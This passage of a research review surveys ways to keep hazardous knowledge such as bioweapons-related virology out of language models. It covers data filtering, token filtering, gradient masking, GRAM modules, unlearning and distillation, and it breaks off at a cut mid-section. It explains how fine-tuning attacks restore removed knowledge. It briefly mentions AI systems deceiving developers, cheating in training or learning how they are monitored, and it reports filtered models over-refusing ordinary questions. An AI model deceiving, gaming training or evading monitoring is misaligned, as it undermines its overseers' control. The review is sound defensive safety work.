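Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning about one hazardous subject without weakening its other abilities, whereas a smaller model loses useful abilities along with dangerous ones. If filtering works, the weights don't contain the hazardous knowledge, so no one can get it by stealing them or jailbreaking the model.

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject the model should not know and "retain domain" for everything it should still know. The first term comes from unlearning and is slightly misleading here, since a filtered model never learned the material.

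### Building the filter

The developer first has to decide which topics to filter out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, because their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy. Others might draw the line differently, and with a subject like biological weapons, each such decision would affect how dangerous the model is and how useful it is to scientists.

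The developer then needs examples of documents to remove and documents to keep. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues started with 24,453 papers on subjects related to biological threats and 66,360 on ordinary biology. A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam, so they used one language model to rewrite papers in those forms and another to label about 75,000 web documents.

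A classifier that does well on synthetic documents can still do poorly on real ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways for Anthropic to detect text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had no labelled documents to test with, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering hazardous and harmless science questions. Prompting Sonnet to classify the documents worked best on this test. But when they combined this classifier with another to filter real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. The most reliable way to test a filter is therefore to train a model on the text it lets through.

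Running a good classifier on every document takes too much computation, so it helps to screen the documents with a simpler method first. O'Brien and colleagues had to check about 410 million documents for the main stage of pretraining. They used a language model to draw up a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from the hazardous papers, then flagged every document that contained two or more of them. Looking up words takes almost no computation, and about 92% of the documents passed without further checks. In the full pipeline, a small neural network then estimates the probability that each flagged document is hazardous. Building and running this pipeline took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

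### Choosing the threshold

The classifier produces a score for each document, and the developer has to choose the score above which to delete. A low threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more useful ones. Here is an invented example with a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous:

| Delete documents that score above | Hazardous documents missed | Useful documents lost |
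|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 40,000 |

At the lowest threshold, the developer discards about 41 useful documents for every hazardous one, because useful documents are so much more common. That may still be the right choice, because the 40,000 lost documents are only 4% of the useful text and much of what they contain will appear elsewhere, while 400 missed documents could be enough to teach the model what the developer wanted to withhold. But the losses fall mostly on subjects close to the hazard, so a 4% loss overall might include half of the virology text.

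In *Deep Ignorance*, the two-stage filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 4 million. The filter's blocklist alone removed 8.42%, or about 35 million. On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so a web page on the genetics of birth defects could easily have contained two of them.

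O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For both filtered models in their main comparison, they filtered the first 500 billion tokens of training data with the blocklist alone. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra scientific text, and here the filtering differed. For one model, they again used the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36% of the documents in this stage. For the other, they used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, with a very low threshold of about 0.01, and removed 4.96%.

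A filter has to cover every stage of training. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through pretraining.

The developer needs a comparison model with the same design and amount of training, but with the hazardous text left in its data. Without one, a low score in the forget domain might mean only that the filtered model is weak in general. The developer has to replace the deleted text so that both models train on the same number of tokens. The developer should also test both models on subjects closely related to the forget domain, where an overly broad filter would do the most damage.

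### How much knowledge filtering removes

Anthropic's result sounds larger than it is. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced performance on hazardous questions by 33%. They used multiple-choice questions with four options from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything truly dangerous. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Since a model that guesses at random would get 25%, they calculated the reduction like this:

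(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The filter lowered the score by about three percentage points. If the models guessed at random when they couldn't answer, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing and the filtered one about 8%. The drop is probably real, since it is several times the stated margin of error of 0.4 points. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model could answer so few questions without guessing that the experiment could not show much. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized.

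*Deep Ignorance* found a larger effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Each training run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The researchers also made the test harder to answer by guessing. On the original biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. They removed 405 questions that three language models could all answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test, they showed the model only the question and measured which of the four answers it gave the highest probability, which leaves less opportunity to guess by comparing the options.

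| Model | Cleaned multiple-choice test | Test without visible options | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing gives 25% on both hazard tests. By Anthropic's method, the first filter removed 42% of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the test without visible options. The second filter removed 50% and 84%. The measured effect of filtering therefore depends heavily on the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If so, the test without visible options is the better measure of knowledge.

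They concluded that filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. This seems about right, although the model with the stricter filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The model with the gentler filter apparently improved, but almost all of the gain came from a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Removing papers about viruses is unlikely to have raised that score by seven points. The difference probably reflects chance or the replacement text, and the same kind of variation could hide a real loss of a point or two.

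### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a subject. In Rathi and Radford's training data, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The filter therefore discarded nonmedical text and still left medical text in the documents it kept.

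They tried labelling each token instead. To get labelled examples, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They chose 600 features related to medicine and labelled the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with related neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels with less compute. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical word or a computing one.

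There are two ways to use the labels. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank marker also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original. Removal worked better, even though it leaves gaps in sentences.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores did not fall noticeably in other sciences or the humanities, although token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. On common health questions, models with token filtering were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model. One answer began with the false claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

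Rathi and Radford summarised the effect as an effective compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to reach an unfiltered model's performance in the forget domain. To calculate it, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of the unfiltered model with equal loss

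At the largest scale, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures rose with model size, which suggests that filtering could work better on larger models.

The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30, because the researchers seem to have extended the trend beyond the models they trained. If the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the largest run used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of that compute would have used about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what the smallest model in the study used. The estimate for document filtering falls within the range of models they trained.

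### What the slowdown would mean in years

A slowdown can be expressed as time if frontier training compute grows at a steady rate. With growth by a factor of g each year, a slowdown of s puts the filtered model behind by

t = log(s) / log(g)

If compute grows fivefold each year and the slowdown stays constant, a 7,000-fold slowdown equals log(7,000) / log(5), or about 5.5 years of growth, and a 30-fold slowdown equals about 2.1 years. A new frontier model with token filtering would then predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered frontier model from about 5.5 years earlier. If compute grew only threefold each year, the gaps would be 8.1 and 3.1 years.

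We can't use this result to predict when a filtered model would become dangerous. Medicine is a huge subject that appears all over the web, while a particular weapon might depend on a few facts in a few papers. That smaller subject could be easier to filter out, or the filter could miss the one document that mattered. The largest model also used only about a 25,000th of the compute at the EU's threshold, and nobody knows whether the slowdown would keep growing, level off or shrink as compute increased to that level.

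Loss is also a poor measure of harm. It averages over every word in a medical text, including many that would be of little use to either a patient or someone planning a poisoning. A model could be years behind on average but still supply the step that someone was stuck on. The slowdown also doesn't apply if a user gives the model the missing text or an attacker trains it further.

### Training the knowledge back in

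Adversarial fine-tuning is further training by someone who wants to restore a capability that the developer removed. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo the filtering by training their models on the hazardous papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the post-training safeguards but didn't restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

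Still, each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers pointed out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They expected good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests had cost over $200,000 to produce, and hazardous data might be even harder to assemble. The need for such data would stop a lone amateur more reliably than a government or a well-funded group.

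Later results are less encouraging. *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in, reports that a filtered model with about a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers. That is roughly the length of a novel, or a 3,000th of the text used in the attacks on the Deep Ignorance models. Actively training the model against medical text during pretraining raised the amount needed to only 2.09 million tokens.

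The two results may not conflict as much as they seem. *DETER* measures loss, and a model might predict medical papers better as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. *Deep Ignorance* measures how well a model answers questions, which is closer to what a would-be attacker needs. The two papers also use different models, subjects and filters.

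Rathi and Radford also used loss. Compared with a leading unlearning method, restoring medical knowledge to their largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The large advantage that *Deep Ignorance* found for document filtering may therefore depend on how the researchers measured it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that missing information need not be the only cause of slow relearning, since rescaling some weights can change how fast a model relearns without changing its answers.

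Filtering probably makes an open-weight model harder to attack, but these experiments give no reliable estimate of how much harder. A developer who would consider the unfiltered model too dangerous to publish should not publish the filtered one on this evidence alone.

### Hazardous text from a user or a search

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that it finds or that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract along with the question.

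The researchers themselves reply that such a model may not add much danger, because someone who already has the paper, or can find it with a search engine, can read it without help. This argument is fairly convincing for a single fact in a single abstract. It is weaker for a frontier agent that can find fifty papers, notice which ones disagree and work out what to try next, because a novice lacks that kind of help.

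However, the test was easy, because picking an answer out of an abstract doesn't require much understanding of biology. A model that has never learned virology might still struggle to apply a paper or explain why a procedure failed. One of the most important unknowns about filtering is how much background knowledge a frontier model needs to make good use of hazardous papers, and multiple-choice tests are unlikely to settle it.

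Other safeguards can partly close this gap. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped the models from using the abstracts. It failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, as did every other defence they tried. But a company that keeps its weights private can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning freely and monitor the model's inputs. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering would help such monitoring, because a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, giving a safety classifier more to detect.

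O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could even make use of the limitation by letting the model consult a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. The knowledge would stay out of the model's weights, and the developer could withdraw a user's access at any time.

### Inference and missed documents in larger models

Larger models might infer what the filter removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered through their training data. It lists as open questions whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data and whether larger models need more extensive filtering. The virus-shell predictions by Anthropic's models make this worry more plausible.

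In experiments so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a great deal from the few examples the filter misses. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A model can derive a consequence of general chemistry, but it is much harder to derive which of several reasonable laboratory methods tends to fail, because people learned that by trying them.

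Labelling errors make missed documents more likely. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They could compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text and training larger models, which learned enough from the remaining text to do reasonably well in the retain domain. However, models trained with more aggressive filters were worse in all areas.

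Good labels would also be harder to get for a frontier model. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to label its data, so it would have to rely on human experts, its previous model, or classifiers that learn to improve on imperfect labels. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token classifiers improved on imperfect labels but document classifiers did not.

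### The cost to useful knowledge

Biologists are the users most likely to notice a biology filter. The loss of biology knowledge looks small on exam questions, but these test textbook knowledge, which appears in many places and so can survive the filter. A researcher working on a vaccine might need the kind of paper that the filter removed. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the Anthropic study measured how well the models help with real research, so both could have missed most of this loss.

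Deleting text may harm a language model even when the text looks worthless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that language models can do best with no filter. The paper doesn't cover hazardous subjects, where the goal is to keep the model ignorant, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume a model loses nothing when a strict filter also removes useful documents. This is less of a concern for a hazard filter that removes 1% of the data than for one that removes 8%.

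A developer could train two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and one with the hazardous knowledge for vetted scientists. Rathi and Radford think the second would not require training from scratch, because filtering has most of its effect early on and the developer could train the removed material back in fairly efficiently. Most users would lose almost nothing by using the filtered version, but the developer would have to protect the second version from theft.

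Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on filtered data could still recognise hazardous requests, since some people worry that they couldn't and would respond unpredictably. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse other questions notably more often. Apparently it only had to detect that the subject was unfamiliar. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents should check for this problem before relying on refusals as a second safeguard.

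### Attitudes and general skills

Filtering is better suited to removing knowledge than to preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which removing toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request using words found throughout its training data, without any special knowledge. A model may also need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

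General skills are a problem for the same reason. A developer could delete every article on hacking, but the model would still learn most of the skill because hacking overlaps so much with programming.

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering might also help with misaligned AI. A developer could remove papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers or cheat in training, which could make the model less able and less inclined to do so. Their study did not test this. Filtering seems more promising for reducing the model's ability than its inclination, because details of how a company monitors its models are specific facts that a model could not easily guess.

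*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, raises the political objection that the same filters could also remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Someone who filtered a public dataset could influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. Developers could partly answer this objection by publishing what their filters cover, but they can't publish everything. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but held back the filtered pretraining dataset as a precaution. An independent auditor with access to the removed text could check that a biology filter removed only biology.

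### Which developers filter

Several large developers have reported filtering their pretraining data for safety. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier developers do some basic filtering, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Deep Ignorance* also cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but says that no developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it tested the result.

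OpenAI was slightly more specific about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In the model card, it said it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Filtering makes particular sense for open-weight models because OpenAI cannot run its own safety classifiers on copies that other people run.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that makers of specialised biology models also filter, for instance by leaving some viruses out of the data for genome models. "Safety filtering" can also refer to removing other kinds of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training. A reader told only that the developer had filtered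 for safety might wrongly assume that the model knew less about weapons.

Anthropic says it doesn't rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons because removing only text directly about them had a relatively small effect, and broader filtering had mixed results. It thought that a filter broad enough to work would make its models much less useful for science, and expected this problem to get worse as models did more of their own research. It gave no figures with this explanation, so outsiders can't judge how good the filters were. But its judgement is about much more capable models than those in the published experiments, so it should count as some evidence against the more optimistic results.

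Developers' reports had not become much more informative by August 2026, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted that model cards often omitted how much data the developer had filtered or how much compute it had used to do so. A useful report would define the forget domain, give the share of text removed, and compare the model in both domains with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. This comparison is difficult at frontier scale because the unfiltered model would cost as much as a second frontier model and would be the one the developer was trying not to build. Developers will probably have to compare pairs of smaller models and extrapolate, so it is important to find out whether the trends hold beyond a few billion parameters.

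## Confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts of the network

A stricter data filter misses less hazardous text but removes more useful text, and filtering produces only one model. Knowledge localisation is meant to solve both problems. The model trains on all the data, but what it learns about the hazardous subject goes into a small part of the network, which the developer can delete afterwards.

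### How selective gradient masking works

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before training, the developer reserves a few weights in every layer for the forget domain. In each layer of their largest model, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.

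A classifier then sorts the training text into text that is clearly hazardous, text that is clearly harmless, and everything else, which stays unlabelled. Call the reserved weights h, all other weights w, and the loss L. The gradient ∂L/∂h shows how the loss would change if h changed slightly, and training moves the weights a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss. The method changes which weights take that step:

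| Text | Weights used to predict it | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | h and w | h ← h − η ∂L/∂h, with w unchanged |
| Labelled harmless | w only, with h set to zero | w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, with h unchanged |
| Unlabelled | h and w | both of the above |

After training, the developer sets h to zero.

The model uses all its weights to predict hazardous text. The other weights can supply grammar and general science, so the reserved weights only have to store what is specific to the hazard. Training on harmless text teaches the other weights to work without the reserved ones, so deleting the reserved weights should do little damage.

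Selective gradient masking is a form of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed as a general way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. The original version blocked the training signal as it passed back through chosen layers. This also changed what the remaining weights learned, and hazardous text could still update some weights that the developer would keep. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient as usual and then discards the unwanted ones. When Shilov and colleagues used the original version to train a model on Wikipedia, its final losses were roughly those that a model trained with a simple data filter had reached after 20% of its training.

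### Why unlabelled hazardous text goes to the same weights

Suppose the classifier misses an article about viruses. Training on it can update any weight, but the reserved weights have already learned from labelled articles on the same subject. They respond strongly to the new article and so receive most of the update. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption.

Shilov and colleagues measured weight updates in a model that had learned English as the retain domain and Spanish as the forget domain. With the masks turned off, Spanish text produced larger updates, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved weights than in the others, and English text did the opposite. However, in the other weights, updates from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why these weights learned so little Spanish. The researchers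 suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

Absorption presumably works best when the missed text resembles the labelled text. Hiding labels at random in an experiment guarantees this resemblance, but a real classifier is more likely to miss documents unlike the ones it catches, such as a forum post full of slang. The method could therefore work better in these experiments than in practice.

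### Removing Spanish from a story model

In their main test of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and compared masking with a filter that removed only the labelled Spanish stories.

Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few stories, while masking got worse more slowly. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only as well as a normal model trained on 965,000. About 0.7% of the information had leaked into the remaining weights. Leakage with a filter is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With masking, leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

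The masked model was worse at English, though. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it was about as good as the filtered model was 80% of the way through training. When all the Spanish text was labelled, filtering removed the model's Spanish ability just as effectively as masking. Masking is therefore worth the loss in performance only if the classifier misses some hazardous text, as any real classifier will.

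Spanish is also easy to isolate because it has its own vocabulary and made up about 60% of the training tokens, neither of which is true of hazardous biology.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

A harder experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to be forgotten. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology. The labels were imperfect, since an article on medicine can contain a lot of biology.

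They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They reported each result as a compute penalty, meaning how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low penalty on all other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
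|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty p corresponds to an effective compute slowdown of 1 / (1 − p), so the slowdown in biology was about 100-fold with masking, 20-fold with the weak filter and 25-fold with the strict one. Because of rounding alone, the 100-fold figure could be anywhere from 67 to 200.

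The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the filtered models used the same compute to train on more general text. Masking had a 5% compute penalty relative to the unfiltered model (the paper also gives 6%). But for a developer choosing between the methods, a better baseline is the weak filter, which got about 16% more out of the same compute.

Shilov and colleagues emphasise that masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter at any given level of performance in other areas. They got a similar result when they made military topics the forget domain. But masking damaged medicine and chemistry much more than the weak filter did. A developer who wanted a good medical assistant might reasonably accept the 20-fold slowdown to preserve the model's medical knowledge.

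The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 92 million biology tokens after masking, 92 million after strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering. All of Wikipedia had supplied about 137 million biology tokens to the original dataset, so an attacker would have needed about two-thirds as much biology text. In another test, the masked model at first recovered faster than a weakly filtered model with equal general ability, which suggests that masking had hidden some of the biology without removing it.

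All these results measure text prediction. The models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers also expect that a masked model could use hazardous text supplied by a user, as a filtered model can.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning requires less training because the developer starts with a finished model. A leading method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity while other text produces roughly the same activity as before. When Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to their Wikipedia model, the method changed weights in only three of the 16 layers. The model regained its biology knowledge after 50 steps of retraining, or 13 million tokens, compared with 350 steps for the masked model.

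An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why models can quickly relearn what they seem to have unlearned. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, including its poor predictions of Korean text, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. Judging by outputs alone, this was close to the best result unlearning could achieve. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

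Suppressed knowledge can return even without hazardous training data. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Its score on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. The researchers then trained the model to follow instructions, using ordinary data without the life-science material, and the score rose to 78.3%. Someone who downloaded such a model and trained it as a customer-service assistant could accidentally restore most of its hazardous knowledge.

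### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues also trained a new, randomly initialised model to copy the English-only one. When later trained on Korean, it learned about as slowly as the English-only model did. A new network has no hidden Korean in its weights and can learn only what the teacher's outputs show. This suggested that unlearning would work better if developers first suppressed the knowledge and then distilled the unlearned model into a new one. The distilled models relearned the suppressed knowledge much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

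To save compute, the developer can damage the unlearned model instead of starting again:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. The developer then distils the undamaged unlearned model into this student. With a larger α, the student takes longer to recover its useful abilities but is harder to retrain on the forbidden subject. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, while a filter has to classify all of it.

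The developer saves less than this suggests, because it has already paid to train the original model. If retraining would cost as much as the first run, the total comes to 1.6 to 1.8 times the cost of that run. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one would pay little extra for the unlearning step and should probably add it. The original model still has to be trained first, as with any newly trained teacher.

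The results were also weaker on a more realistic task. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google, hazardous knowledge came back more slowly, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Other robust unlearning methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That may be right, but they didn't test it at full scale.

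### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Jin and colleagues tried to localise hazardous knowledge in models that had already been pretrained. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the router chose unusually often for hazardous text. They then trained the new experts on hazardous text and the old ones on general text, while teaching the router to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used a light version of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remained.

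On Qwen3.5, the biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. MMLU fell 5.2 points from the original Qwen3.5, mostly in biology and health. The paper reports a drop of less than three points because it compares the model just before and just after deleting the experts.

The headline result is that the score rose only to 42.8% after ordinary instruction training. But the researchers did that training with the extra experts still attached and deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public model can't, because they don't have the experts. The paper also includes a test closer to that person's situation:

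| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology score |
|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% |
| Experts deleted, no clean-up | 62.9% |
| Experts deleted, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% |
| Cleaned-up model after ordinary instruction training | 63.0% |

Instruction training returned the score almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. The simplest explanation is that it undid the RMU step, while the knowledge in the deleted experts did not return. Of the other two models, Intern-S2 showed the same pattern and Gemma 4 recovered less. Deleting experts seems to remove knowledge more durably than RMU does, but in Qwen3.5 deletion accounted for only about 20 of the 51 points removed. Localising knowledge from the start of training is probably more reliable than moving it later.

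### Getting two models from one training run

The model is supposed to have its full abilities until the developer deletes the reserved weights. The developer could therefore use one training run to produce a full model for vetted users and a limited one for everyone else. But weights isolated enough that deleting them cleanly removes a subject may not learn that subject well.

This happened in the Wikipedia experiment. Before deletion, the masked model had an 85% compute penalty in biology, so it predicted biology only as well as a normal model trained with 15% of the compute and would be of little use to a biologist. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but it also cut the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%. An 88% penalty is about an 8-fold slowdown, well below the weak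 filter's 20-fold.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed a successor called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The researchers, mostly from the company AE Studio and working with Anthropic, added a separate group of neurons for each hazardous subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, they used groups for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each group can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 models. A virology laboratory, for example, could use a model with the virology neurons but not the cybersecurity ones.

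GRAM performed about as well as separately filtered models, and producing five versions took a fifth as much training compute. Roland and colleagues tested it on models of up to five billion parameters and found that the gap in a subject between a model meant to lack it and a normal model of the same size widened as the models grew. They caution, however, that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were meant to lack.

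They also removed the labels from half the data. With its modules deleted, GRAM then performed in the forget domains like a normal model 60% of the way through training, while filtered models performed like one 85% of the way through. GRAM clearly worked better than filtering, but these figures correspond to slowdowns of only about 1.7-fold and 1.2-fold. A model 1.7-fold behind would catch up within months if compute grew fivefold a year.

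A simpler alternative is to train the model on filtered data and then train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, on the hazardous subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. It did worse when several adapters were active together, and like filtering, it depended on good labels. But it has a safety advantage, because the developer trains the limited model first and can decide later whether to create the full one.

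### The risk of keeping the full model

Deleting the reserved weights protects the public version against jailbreaks in the same way filtering does. But a full version kept for vetted users carries the same risks of theft and internal harm as a large model kept in-house, and those users could also misuse it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that public use accounts for 60% of a frontier model's added biological risk, and theft and internal use account for the other 40%. If removing the knowledge eliminates 90% of each, a filtered model removes 90% of the total added risk. A developer who deletes the reserved weights from the public version but keeps the full model removes 54% (90% of 60%), minus whatever risk the vetted users add. Deleting every copy of the reserved weights right after training would remove nearly 90%, but the developer would lose the full model.

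The developer could store the reserved weights separately and guard them more closely than the rest. Their small size makes this easier, but it also makes them easier to steal. Each module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model had 49.2 million parameters, which would take about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the developer had published the limited model, a thief would need only that file to rebuild the full one. Releasing a model's weights openly is therefore riskier with localisation than with filtering, unless the developer destroys the removed part.

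No developer appears to have reported using selective gradient masking or GRAM in a frontier model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model, is not sure it ever will, and has not tested it at frontier scale. Roland and colleagues warn that GRAM would add complexity, which frontier developers may prefer to avoid. They also don't know how to combine it with post-training, which could spread the hazardous knowledge back into the shared weights. A developer choosing a substitute today can run a filter with existing tools, but would have to solve these problems before relying on removable weights.

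## Leaving a dangerous skill out of later training

Data filtering and removable weights both change what a model learns in pretraining. A developer can instead pretrain on everything and never let the model practise a dangerous skill in post-training. This takes less work because the developer doesn't have to classify trillions of tokens or redesign the network. Anthropic did this with several Claude models in 2026 and published their hacking scores beside those of a stronger model, so outsiders can see how much of the skill these models picked up anyway.

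### How practice builds a skill

In the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the grader's score for each attempt with the average:

advantage = score of one attempt − average score of all attempts

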